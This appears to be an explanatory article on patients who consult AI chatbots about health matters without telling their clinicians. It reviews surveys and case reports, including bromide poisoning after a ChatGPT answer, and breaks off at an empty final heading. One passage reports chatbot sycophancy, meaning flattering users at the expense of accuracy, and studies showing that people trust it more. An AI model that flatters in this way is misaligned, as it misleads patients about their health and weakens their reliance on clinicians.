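# Hidden AI consultation: clients who do not tell their doctor, therapist or lawyer, and how assistants should respond

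## What hidden AI consultation is and why it matters to professional advice

Hidden AI consultation means asking an AI chatbot about a matter that a doctor, therapist or lawyer is also advising on, without telling that professional. The chatbot may be a general one, such as ChatGPT, or one made for health or legal questions. In an invented example, a 60-year-old woman takes tablets for high blood pressure and has begun to feel light-headed when she stands up. Two weeks before a doctor's appointment, she describes this to a chatbot, which lists several possible causes, including the tablets and vertigo from an inner ear disorder. She decides that vertigo fits, but also stops the tablets to be safe. At the appointment, she tells her doctor that she has been "getting vertigo" and does not mention that she stopped the tablets or used a chatbot.

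Her choice of word matters because a doctor who hears "vertigo", a sensation of spinning, will think of the ear, while light-headedness on standing suggests a drop in blood pressure, a common side effect of drugs like hers. Her blood pressure is high at the appointment because she has stopped taking her tablets, and a doctor who believes she still takes them may raise the dose. The visit would have gone wrong even if every item in the chatbot's list had been medically sound.

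*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that about six in ten adults who use AI for health advice do so before a consultation. Patients who prepare with AI may still tell their doctor, so those who hide it need to be counted separately.

### Source and content

The woman could have disclosed the source or the content to her doctor. Disclosure of the source means telling a professional that the client consulted an AI. Disclosure of the content means telling the professional the idea, question or action that came from the AI, whether or not the client names the AI.

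A patient can tell her doctor that she consulted a chatbot without saying what she did about her medication, or the reverse. If she says only that she asked ChatGPT about her dizziness, the doctor will go on believing that she takes her blood pressure tablets. If she says instead that she stopped them two weeks ago because she thought they made her dizzy, the doctor can interpret her blood pressure correctly, whether the idea came from a chatbot, her sister or the leaflet in the box. When the doctor is deciding what to prescribe, what she says about the tablets matters more than where she got the idea.

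In one documented case, the content of an AI consultation reached the doctor. In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients in China recorded their AI use and medical visits for four weeks. A doctor had recommended red-light and ozone therapy to one of them, a woman with vaginitis. She asked an AI about it and read that one seven-day round was enough and that more could damage the tissue. She decided to stop after one round and later discussed the decision with her doctor, who agreed that it was workable. The doctor did not need to know where the plan came from to judge it.

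Hidden AI consultation matters more in psychiatry, because the psychiatrist may need to see the conversation itself. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a literature review on patients' use of chatbots, advises clinicians to ask what the patient typed as well as what the chatbot concluded, because the patient's own messages may be the earliest and most telling evidence of illness. For instance, a patient may have been describing a growing delusion to a chatbot for weeks. A psychiatrist can ask to see such a conversation only after learning that it exists.

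### What each professional relies on the client to tell

Doctors depend on patients to describe their history and symptoms and to say honestly what they take. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient who leaves out a current medicine, so the clinician unknowingly prescribes another that is unsafe to take with it.

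A therapist needs to hear what the client thinks, including thoughts the client would rather avoid. Cognitive behavioural therapy works by identifying a client's distorted beliefs and having the client test them against evidence, which is hard to do if the client never mentions them. Therapy also depends on the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between therapist and client and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Reviews cited in *From Alliance to Nexus* link a stronger alliance to better outcomes across schools of therapy. Therapists sometimes have to challenge a client, which can temporarily weaken the relationship. If the client takes the resulting grievance to a chatbot, the therapist may not know there is anything to repair.

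A lawyer needs to know the facts, including unfavourable ones, and who else has heard them. The second need has no close equivalent in medicine and comes from the rules on secrecy. A duty of confidentiality forbids professionals from passing on what a client tells them, with some exceptions. Privilege lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer, even when a court or an opponent demands them. A client can lose privilege by sharing those communications with an outsider, and US courts have begun to rule on what happens when clients share case details with a chatbot. Telling a chatbot about a case can therefore matter to the lawyer, whatever the chatbot replied.

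Clients kept things from professionals long before chatbots existed. Levy and colleagues surveyed two online samples of US adults in 2015, one of all ages and one of people aged 50 and over. In the two samples respectively, 22.5% and 17.6% had at some time avoided telling a clinician that they had not taken a prescription drug as instructed. More had hidden their disagreement with a recommendation (45.7% and 31.4%). The reason respondents chose most often was that they did not want to be judged or lectured. The samples were not representative, and the survey asked whether people had ever withheld such information, so the figures do not show how often it happens.

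The closest older parallel is complementary medicine, such as herbal remedies taken alongside a doctor's prescription. *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers*, a systematic review, found that patients who kept quiet about it most often said they feared disapproval, followed by not being asked and then by thinking it unimportant. Patients who did tell their provider most often said they did so because the provider had asked. This makes it harder to blame the chatbot for any particular silence, since the woman with the blood pressure tablets might have stopped taking them on her own and hidden that too.

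### The three-party model

AI may add another participant to the interpretation of the problem. In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) describe a shift from a two-party relationship, in which patient and clinician work out together what the symptoms mean, to a three-party one in which an AI system also shares authority. By authority they mean the capacity to shape how a person understands symptoms, risks and options, which does not include responsibility. The clinician is still responsible for the treatment, but nobody has clearly settled who is responsible for the chatbot's advice.

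In their diagram, solid lines join the patient to both the clinician and the AI. The line between clinician and AI is dotted because the clinician ordinarily sees the AI's output only when the patient brings it along. They focus on systems that combine what a user types with data from wearable devices or medical records, a somewhat narrower subject than chatbots in general. Campos, Wolfe and colleagues had drawn a similar triangle a year earlier in *Generative AI as Third Agent* (2025), in which both clinicians and patients use AI. They thought that AI might ease or interrupt communication between the two, and they left open how far people would acknowledge its use during a visit.

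Xie and colleagues expect the clinician to mediate between the medical evidence, the patient's values and the AI's account of the problem, but a clinician cannot do this without knowing that the patient has consulted an AI. Hidden consultation also makes it harder to test their model of a three-party relationship between patient, clinician and AI. Their proposed measures include the number of visits in which patients introduce AI-generated material and the number of recorded disagreements between AI and clinician, and both would miss every patient who says nothing. Xie and colleagues present the three-party relationship as an emerging concern and say that nobody has yet established it as a fact about clinical care.

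### How silence could lead to harm

Kahlon and colleagues use the term "clinical blind spot" for the gap between what the practitioner knows and what has already changed how the patient presents. They acknowledge that its effects on diagnosis, adherence to treatment and the therapeutic alliance are still a working hypothesis. Hidden AI use could matter in at least four ways, all of them also working hypotheses. Most of the available evidence is about what happens when people consult AI or other online sources. To isolate the effect of keeping the consultation hidden, researchers would have to compare patients who consult an AI and tell their practitioner with similar patients who consult one and don't tell.

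One way AI consultation can affect professional advice is by changing how patients describe their symptoms. In *More than Decision Support*, 18 of the 25 patients said that AI had guided them in describing their symptoms or preparing for a visit. This can help. A young woman with an ear problem had learned the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection from an AI, and she raised the possibility with her doctor. He asked whether she was sure about a popping sound, examined her again and confirmed the infection. But it could mislead when the term a patient picks up is wrong, as "vertigo" was in the invented case, because the doctor may mistake the patient's interpretation for an observation. A careful doctor will ask what the patient means by the term, as careful doctors did before AI, but this depends on having the time and some reason to ask.

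A patient may also arrive with a fixed expectation. Neumann, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults*, surveyed 93 clinical psychologists in Austria. Some described patients who already had a diagnosis in mind, answered interviews and questionnaires to fit it, and resisted other explanations. One patient rejected a diagnosis of bipolar disorder because an AI had given a different answer. The survey only weakly supports a claim about hidden chatbot use, because the psychologists were mostly thinking of social media and online self-tests. In addition, 45% of them had met patients who openly announced their self-diagnosis, which a psychologist can at least discuss with the patient.

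The third possibility is that the patient has already acted. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) raises the concern that people may start treatment at home on a chatbot's advice, using over-the-counter medicines, leftover prescriptions or a change of diet, with no clinician to stop them. Such harm would be easy to undercount because hardly anyone is likely to search a patient's chat history after a bad outcome. Even successful home treatment can confuse a later examination. Campos, a patient advocate, used several chatbots to plan treatment for his elderly father's severe rash while the family waited months for a dermatologist. The plan included dietary changes and a steroid cream, and he checked its suggestions by searching the web and emailing medical professionals. The rash had mostly cleared by the time of the appointment. If Campos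 and his father had not mentioned the cream, the dermatologist would have seen nearly healthy skin and had no way to know why.

Finally, hidden consultation could affect professional advice by changing how trust develops. Kahlon and colleagues describe trust as growing in a cycle in which the patient discloses something, the clinician responds usefully, and the relationship deepens. If a patient confides in a chatbot first, part of that cycle happens without the clinician. This idea is plausible but almost untested. Kahlon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ten studies on AI and physician-patient communication, of which only two measured trust and none measured it directly over the long term.

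Clinicians describe both good and bad effects of patients consulting AI. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a survey of psychiatrists in South Korea, one respondent recalled an angry patient who no longer trusted the attending psychiatrist because ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis. The patient had entered only the symptoms they acknowledged, and the respondent thought the psychiatrist had been right. Another respondent had a patient who regularly summarised AI conversations at appointments and asked for an opinion on them, which seemed to make good use of a short visit. Patients and clinicians may also judge the same visits differently. In the experiment *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot reported worse communication with their physicians, but the physicians found these patients better prepared.

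### How a chatbot differs from a web search or a friend

People have looked up their symptoms online for decades, and doctors' worries about "Dr. Google" were much like today's worries about chatbots. As many as half of Americans seek health information on the internet, and Campos and colleagues note that there is no evidence that this has harmed health outcomes or relations with clinicians. This is a fair reason to doubt that chatbots will do worse.

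Consulting a chatbot may differ from using a traditional search engine because the chatbot interprets the information for the user. A search engine returns ranked links, and the user has to read them, compare them and decide which apply, which they may do badly. A chatbot, as Xie and colleagues point out, produces a fluent recommendation fitted to the user's own details, which a patient may take as equal or superior to a clinician's judgement. It also adapts to the user's replies.

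A friend's advice is personal and fluent too. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026), Shaddy Saba, a social work researcher at New York University, said that therapists should ask about AI use without treating it as good or bad, just as they would not condemn a client for consulting a friend. But few friends are available at every hour for every small question. Of the 587 diary entries in which the Chinese patients recorded a consultation, 478 involved only AI and 29 only a clinician. All the patients had used AI for health before they joined the study, so the proportions would look different in the general population. Several patients came to speak of the chatbot as a friend or companion, and one valued being able to go into extreme detail without fear of dismissal.

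Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, and people seem to respond well to this. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's performance as 6% to 8% more trustworthy than a non-sycophantic model's. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks as they discussed topics such as relationships and everyday habits with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or without one. Participants generally preferred to discuss such topics with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the agreeable AI than among those with the neutral one. The effect was modest, and it came from people feeling understood rather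 than becoming more certain. The topics were not medical, but if the same holds for patients, correcting a chatbot's facts may not make it less appealing to them.

A chatbot conversation usually leaves a written record, unlike a talk with a friend. A patient can bring that record to an appointment, and the other side in a lawsuit may ask to see it.

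## How many people consult AI and how many say so: the surveys

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. The share was 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. In the same period, 80% had asked a health professional.

Other pollsters get somewhat different figures. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons in a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, give 25%, from a late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 adults by the polling company Gallup and the non-profit West Health. All three samples were nationally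 representative.

Some of the difference is growth, but question wording probably matters more. In October, Pew asked whether people got health information from chatbots "at least sometimes", and only about two in ten said they did, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). In June, Pew instead asked about specific uses, such as understanding lab results or working out what was causing a symptom, which may have reminded people of things they had forgotten. Chatbot use in general was growing slowly by then, from 49% of adults in February to 51% in June (Pew Research Center, 2026). A later KFF poll asked about frequency and found that 29% of adults turned to AI for health advice at least monthly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

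### How many users have a professional to tell

People can hide their AI use from a doctor only if they see one about the same problem. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional. Multiplying these figures by the shares of adults who used AI for each purpose gives a rough estimate of how many had a chance to tell a professional about it: about 17% of US adults for physical health (29% × 58%) and about 7% for mental health (16% × 42%).

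West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts a quarter of US adults at just over 66 million people, so 17% would be about 45 million. This estimate is loose because KFF interviewed only 407 people who had used AI for physical health and 234 who had used it for mental health, with margins of error of 6 and 8 percentage points. It also leaves out people who turned to AI only after an appointment. Raynes and Maese found that, among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% did so afterwards. Someone who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot after an appointment can't mention it until the next visit, if there is one.

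Young adults are the most likely to use AI for health and the least likely to follow up with a doctor. KFF found that 36% of those aged 18 to 29 had used AI for physical health in the past year, and that 21% had done so without then seeing a doctor. More than half of the young users therefore had no follow-up visit where they could mention the AI.

Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users had skipped seeing a provider because of what AI told them, and they project this to 14 million adults. The projection looks too high, because 14% of the 66 million who had ever used AI for health would be about 9 million, and recent users are only some of them.

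None of these three organisations has published a figure for how many patients told a clinician. Raynes and Maese report that 46% of users felt more confident talking to a provider after using AI, but this does not show whether they mentioned the AI. KFF asked about follow-up visits but reports no result on what patients said at them. In its published list of questions for the March poll, KFF also withholds 17 for later release. On disclosure by doctors to patients, Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 72% of adults think it extremely or very important that doctors tell patients about their own use of AI. Pew's list also mentions an unreleased question labelled DOCKNOWAI, which could refer to doctors knowing about a patient's AI use or, just as easily, to what doctors know about AI.

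The available figures on patients who don't disclose their AI use come from a survey of Polish social media users, a survey of young Americans and a company's survey of patients.

### Poland: 428 of 519 answered "No"

Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) asked about disclosure most directly, in *Generative AI use before medical visits*. They surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland in March and April, of whom 880 had used AI for a health matter and 519 had used it before a medical visit. They asked, in Polish, "Did you tell your physician that you had used AI in this matter?" Of the 519, 428 (82.5%) answered No and 62 (11.9%) answered Yes. The other 29 did not remember or said the question did not apply.

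Wójcik and colleagues warn against reading this as four in five patients hiding AI use from their doctor. They asked about AI use "before a medical visit" without checking that the visit took place. Some people may have used AI, felt reassured and stayed at home, and then truthfully answered that they had told no physician. This is a real possibility, since 144 of the 519 respondents said they had at some time given up a visit because the AI's answer suggested they did not need one.

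Among the 284 people who said they had never given up a visit for that reason, 235 (82.7%) answered No, almost the same share as in the whole group, so skipped visits of this kind do not seem to explain the result. But people miss appointments for other reasons too, and the questionnaire did not link the AI use, the visit and the silence to a single illness.

The sample is a bigger problem. Wójcik recruited mainly through Instagram, starting from her own account, which was mostly about AI and its uses at work. She asked the owners of 15 other accounts, on subjects such as fashion, travel and parenting, to share the invitation, and 101 accounts eventually did. Two-thirds of respondents were under 45, compared with about 42% of Polish adults, and 84% had used AI for health, well over twice the US figures. The researchers had no timestamps or device data to rule out repeated or automated responses.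 Trust in AI also fell steeply with age, from an average of 4.2 out of 5 among people aged 25 to 34 to 1.8 among those over 65. The correlation of −0.76 is unusually strong for a single attitude question, which is another reason to repeat the study before relying on its percentages.

### Young Americans: most told nobody

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, used a much better sample but asked a broader question. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel run by the research institute RAND. They found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those users had not told anyone. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes this use as getting advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous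 or stressed. A similar survey a year earlier found that 13.1% had used chatbots this way.

"Anyone" includes friends and parents, so the figure doesn't measure how many people kept their AI use from professionals. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) comes closer, reporting that 28.0% told friends and 16.4% told trusted adults, a group that includes parents, teachers and physicians.

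No more than 16.4% of these users told a physician, because the second figure covers anyone who told a trusted adult, who could have been a parent or teacher instead. AJMC's wording leaves some doubt about whether 16.4% is a share of all users or only of those who told somebody, but the limit holds either way. The first reading is more likely, because on the second, more than half of those who told somebody would have told neither a friend nor a trusted adult.

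Many of these young people may not have been seeing a physician, so we can't conclude that at least 83.6% hid their chatbot use from one. If, for illustration, 300 of the 1,000 users were seeing a physician about their mental health, and all 164 who told a trusted adult were among them and told that physician, then more than half of the young people with a physician would have been open about it. If only 30 had told their physician, the share would be one in ten, and the published figures are compatible with both cases.

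In the survey, chatbot advice and medical care often overlapped. Young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice about it, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. McBain and colleagues could have calculated how many of this group had told a physician, but the sample contained only about 190 chatbot users, so the estimate would have been imprecise.

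### Zocdoc: 23% of an uncertain group

Zocdoc, a US company for booking medical appointments, commissioned a survey of 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthcare providers. Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that more than one in five patients had hidden AI use from their doctor, and that nearly another 25% had not but would. *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health*, from the news aggregator Particle News, gives the figures as 23% and 24%. Among Gen Z patients, the youngest adults, 77% had hidden their AI use or would.

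Zocdoc does not say whether the percentages are shares of all patients or only of those who use AI. Only "more than one in four" of the 1,000 patients surveyed had ever asked AI a health question, so perhaps 270 people. If 23% is a share of all patients, about 230 people had hidden their AI use, or about 85% of those who had asked AI a health question. If it is a share of AI users, about 62 people had hidden it.

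The first reading fits the other answer better, since "haven't yet but would" makes sense as a question for people who have not used AI. It would also bring Zocdoc's result surprisingly close to the Polish one. But this is a guess, because Zocdoc's article does not reproduce the questionnaire. The article does not explain how Zocdoc found its respondents either, and a company that earns money from appointments has an interest in concluding that patients should talk to their doctors more. The 23% suggests that some patients knowingly hide AI use, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many do.

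### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Survey | What respondents reported | Who is in the denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wójcik and colleagues | Not telling a physician about AI use "in this matter" | 519 Polish adults who used AI before a medical visit that may not have taken place | 82.5% |
| McBain and colleagues | Not telling anyone at all | US users of chatbots for mental health advice, aged 12 to 21 | 63.3% |
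| Zocdoc | Having hidden AI use from a doctor | US patients, either all of them or only AI users | About 23% |

The same person could give a different impression in each survey. Suppose the invented patient who stopped her blood pressure tablets after asking a chatbot about her light-headedness told her sister about the chatbot but didn't tell her doctor. In the Polish survey, she would have answered No and been among the 82.5% who did. If McBain and colleagues had surveyed people her age, she would have counted as someone who had told somebody. Her answer to Zocdoc's question would have depended on whether she thought she had hidden the chatbot, and she might not think so if it simply never came up.

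Deliberately hiding something and simply not mentioning it are probably both common. Among the 428 Polish respondents who answered No, 29% said they had not thought it important and 16% said there had been no time, though many of them gave other reasons as well. The patient's intention makes no difference to a doctor interpreting a blood pressure reading. It matters more to anyone trying to change the behaviour, because a reminder is enough for a patient who forgot but may be ignored by one who is afraid.

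All three surveys also measured only whether people disclosed the source. A patient who said "I've read that these tablets can make you dizzy, so I stopped taking them" would have told her doctor the important part but still counted as not disclosing. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston whom Zocdoc interviewed, says he more often sees patients attribute what they got from AI to something else. The Polish answers suggest something similar. Of the 880 people who had used AI for health, 436 said they had questioned a physician's diagnosis or recommendations after using it. Among the 827 for whom the question applied, 551 had asked for further tests, a second opinion or both. By comparison, only 62 pre-visit users said they had told a physician about the AI. Wójcik and colleagues do not report how the answers overlap, and some people may have questioned the doctor only in their own minds, but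 many probably brought up the chatbot's ideas without saying where they came from.

It is more worrying when patients act on their own. In the Polish survey, 377 of the 880 users had changed some health behaviour because of AI without first consulting a physician. More than half of these had changed their diet or supplements, nearly half had taken over-the-counter medicines, and 56 had stopped a medication. The survey did not establish whether those 56 were taking prescription drugs or whether they later told a doctor they had stopped. Asking about this would have been more useful to clinicians than another measure of how many patients mentioned ChatGPT.

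A better survey would start with people who had consulted AI about a problem and then seen a professional about it. Separate questions would cover what they told the professional about the AI and what they said about any idea or action that came from it. KFF's question on follow-up visits already identifies roughly the right people.

All three surveys are also about health, so they don't cover people who ask a chatbot about a divorce that a lawyer is handling. There is no good reason to assume that the same share of legal clients would not tell their lawyer. Legal clients may be less embarrassed than patients but have more to lose from a written record of the conversation.

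### Why people say they keep quiet

Fear of how the doctor will react is the leading reason in both surveys that asked. Wójcik and colleagues let the 428 people who answered No choose as many reasons as they liked:

| Reason | All who answered No (428) | Those who had not given up a visit because of AI (235) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a negative reaction from the physician | 87.9% | 86.4% |
| Not wanting to undermine the physician's authority | 72.7% | 74.9% |
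| The physician did not ask | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| Did not consider it important | 29.2% | 31.1% |
| No time | 16.4% | 15.7% |

The paper's summary gives the figures for the smaller group, 86.4% and 74.9%, because these people had not reported staying away from a doctor on the AI's advice. The figures for the larger group are similar.

The top two reasons overlap heavily. Of the 428 people, 376 chose fear and 311 chose authority, so at least 259 chose both. The motives are still different. A patient who fears a bad reaction might speak freely to a doctor who seemed relaxed about AI, while one who doesn't want to undermine the doctor or harm their relationship might be most careful with a doctor she likes. No survey has tested this, although Zocdoc reports that patients with a trusted provider were 17% more likely to say they had consulted AI. Zocdoc gives no starting figure for that relative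 difference, and patients who are open by nature may find it easier to trust their doctors.

In Zocdoc's survey, 39% worried that their doctor would judge them, 38% that the doctor would not approve and 31% that the doctor would dismiss them. These figures look much lower than the Polish 87.9%, but Zocdoc split into three options what Wójcik and colleagues put into one, so the two surveys may agree closely or hardly at all. The share of Zocdoc's respondents with at least one of these worries could be anywhere from 39%, if the same people gave all three answers, to nearly everyone, if few people gave more than one.

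A fixed list of reasons also limits what people can say. Wójcik and colleagues based their list on comments from 30 people who tested the questionnaire, and it had no option for privacy or for having told the doctor what the AI said without mentioning AI. Only 4% chose "other", which may mean that the list covered most people's reasons or that few bothered to consider other reasons.

Some people are already reluctant to discuss a health concern when they turn to a chatbot. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 18% of adults, about half of those who used chatbots for health, did so to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. KFF found that 36% of users said a major reason they used AI was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 21% of recent users in Raynes and Maese's survey had turned to it because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. A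 patient who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing symptom may well hide the symptom itself from the doctor, which would be a bigger problem than not mentioning the chatbot. A doctor who asked only about chatbot use might still not hear about the symptom.

These reasons resemble the ones patients gave before chatbots existed. Fear of judgement or disapproval also came first in Levy and colleagues' surveys and among patients who kept quiet about complementary medicine. Apart from the answer about authority, the Polish respondents' top three reasons come in the same order as those for complementary medicine, although the second and third are nearly tied. The older surveys covered different things, so they cannot show whether AI has made patients more or less secretive. They do make it likely that much of today's silence about AI comes from an older habit of keeping things from clinicians. Many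 of Levy and colleagues' respondents had not told a clinician that they disagreed, and a chatbot can give such patients more reasons to disagree.

### What professionals say they want

Zocdoc concludes that patients' fear of their doctors' reaction is largely unfounded. Of the providers it surveyed, 77% felt positive about patients using AI for medical questions, and 60% preferred that patients use AI rather than a traditional internet search. Nearly 80% wanted patients to tell them if they had consulted AI before a visit, and nearly 80% said that patients who had used AI tended to ask more thoughtful questions.

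Of the same providers, 83% had needed to correct misinformation that patients brought from AI, 63% said that such patients took up more visit time as a result, and 60% said that patients' AI use could create additional work overall. The need for corrections is also a reason to want to be told, since a doctor can only correct a mistake she hears about. The 83% includes any provider who has ever had to correct something, which is a low threshold after a year or two of widespread chatbot use.

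The figures suggest that patients overestimate the risk, but calling their fears "largely unfounded" is too strong. Fears of being corrected or of using up a short appointment have some basis. If 77% of providers feel positive, nearly one in four does not, and a patient usually cannot tell in advance which kind she has. Providers may also respond differently at the end of a long clinic than they do in a survey.

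Psychologists seem more divided. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an online survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists in April 2026. Of these, 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, and 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. The survey also found that 97% thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. Yet among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had heard or noticed that patients felt supported or validated by them.

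News accounts have blurred this survey's main finding. According to the association, more than three-quarters of psychologists said that their patients were discussing AI in therapy. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of psychologists said their patients "are using AI". Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, writes of patients turning to AI for mental health support, which is narrower, since the survey also covered patients who used chatbots for fun. The association's wording matters because patients who discuss their use of AI with their psychologist have disclosed it.

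The 77% figure counts psychologists, not patients. Suppose 100 psychologists have 40 patients each. If 77 of them each have one patient who talks about using a chatbot, the survey result is 77%, although only about 2% of all the patients have mentioned it. The result is the same if every patient of those 77 psychologists talks about it. The same limit applies to the findings that 39% of psychologists had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional. The association notes that the survey captures only what psychologists see of their patients, so it may miss much of the AI use.

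The response rate was also low. The association invited more than 22,000 psychologists and reports a completion rate of 6.3%. With 1,242 respondents, that rate implies about 19,700 invitations, perhaps because the association excluded e-mails that never arrived. On either count, fewer than one in ten completed the survey, and psychologists whose patients had brought up chatbots may have been the most eager to answer. The survey is good evidence that some clients tell their therapists about AI, and that therapists' reactions may depend on which client tells them.

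## Clinical case reports in which AI use came to light late

Surveys can estimate how many patients don't tell their clinicians about using AI, while case reports describe a single patient's history, treatment and recovery. Clinicians usually write them because something about the case was unusual. In the published cases involving chatbots, some clinicians learned about the AI use in the emergency department and others only after weeks of treatment, though few of the patients clearly meant to hide it.

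### Bromide in place of table salt

A widely cited case began when a man tried to remove chloride from his diet. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes how the 60-year-old came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no medical or psychiatric history, and at first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements. After he was admitted, he told doctors that he followed several dietary restrictions and distilled his own water. He mentioned only later that he had consulted ChatGPT and then spent three months using sodium bromide, obtained online, in place of table salt (sodium chloride).

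The man probably did not hide this deliberately. Someone asked about medicines and supplements might not think to mention table salt, and Eichenberger and colleagues do not report that anyone asked him about salt or AI. He was also becoming psychotic. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape.

The doctors worked out the cause from his blood tests. Their laboratory's chloride test also detects high levels of bromide, so his chloride appeared to be 126 mmol/L, above the normal maximum of 108. This distorted his anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate. The gap is normally positive, but his was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. With advice from poison specialists, the doctors ruled out other explanations and diagnosed bromide poisoning, or bromism, which was familiar to doctors a century ago, when many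 over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. A specialised test eventually put his bromide level at more than 200 times the upper end of the reference range.

The man described the salt swap and ChatGPT only as he improved. At the same time he reported recent acne, tiredness and insomnia, which also fitted bromism. His account confirmed what the doctors already suspected and identified the source of the bromide, which they needed to know to keep him from taking it again at home. He could have told them the source without mentioning ChatGPT. If he had named the sodium bromide on arrival, they might have reached the diagnosis sooner, but he was already badly poisoned, so nobody can tell how much this would have shortened his three-week hospital stay.

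ChatGPT's role in the case is less certain than the poisoning. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation, and they infer from the dates that the man used version 3.5 or 4.0. They know about the reply only from him. During his recovery, he recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride. They suspect the reply concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a remark that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man could have received a similar answer, though he had also studied nutrition at college and regarded the swap as a personal experiment. Most of the harm came from what he did with the information, and his silence added at most a delay.

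### Reassurance, alarm and a borrowed symptom

Not telling the doctor about AI use mattered even less in an older case of delayed care, from the time of ChatGPT 3.5. Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe a 63-year-old man who began to see double within days of a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who performed it thought the symptom was a harmless after-effect, but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back.

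When it did, the man was already wondering about a stroke. He hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT replied that it was possible and usually temporary, and that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can be a warning of a stroke. He went home after two days without lasting symptoms.

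Several things contributed to the delay that the report's title blames on ChatGPT. A doctor had reassured the man before ChatGPT did, and he ignored the advice to seek help that both gave him. His choice of question also mattered. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether visual disturbances after the procedure could be a stroke, its answer included advice not to delay seeking care. The man later described the doctors' explanation as partly incomprehensible and praised ChatGPT's as precise and understandable, so he may have followed ChatGPT's answer because he could understand it.

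A chatbot can also get someone to hospital faster. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a man in his early sixties who mistook chest discomfort, toothache and a cold sweat for dental trouble or tiredness. He entered his symptoms into a chatbot twice, and both times the reply was to contact emergency services immediately. Eleven minutes after the symptoms began, he told his family to call an ambulance, and cardiologists reopened a coronary artery that was 99% blocked. He had listed his symptoms, while the other patient had asked a narrow question, and he used a much newer chatbot, in August 2025. Either could explain the difference. Two cases can't show whether chatbots prevent more emergency visits than they prompt.

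Both men seem to have described their symptoms to the hospital accurately. In *Navigating clinical care when patients consult ChatGPT first*, a post on the blog of Healthcasts, a company that runs an online community for clinicians, Ben. K retells an ophthalmologist's anecdote about a patient who did not. The patient complained of a curtain cutting across the field of vision. This is the textbook description of a retinal detachment, an emergency in which the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye comes loose. After the examination pointed to something benign, the patient admitted that the real symptoms had been brief and less alarming. ChatGPT had suggested a detachment, and the patient had feared that the doctor would miss it unless the patient used the right words.

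The story is second-hand and undated, and no medical record supports it, so it has less weight than a case report. It does suggest a different motive, since this patient exaggerated to be taken seriously, whereas the invented patient with "vertigo" repeated a wrong word in good faith. An ophthalmologist can check such an account by looking into the eye, but a doctor who hears an equally polished account of stomach pain may have to order scans. The patient could have avoided the problem by saying "I'm worried that my retina is detaching".

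### A drug that seemed not to work

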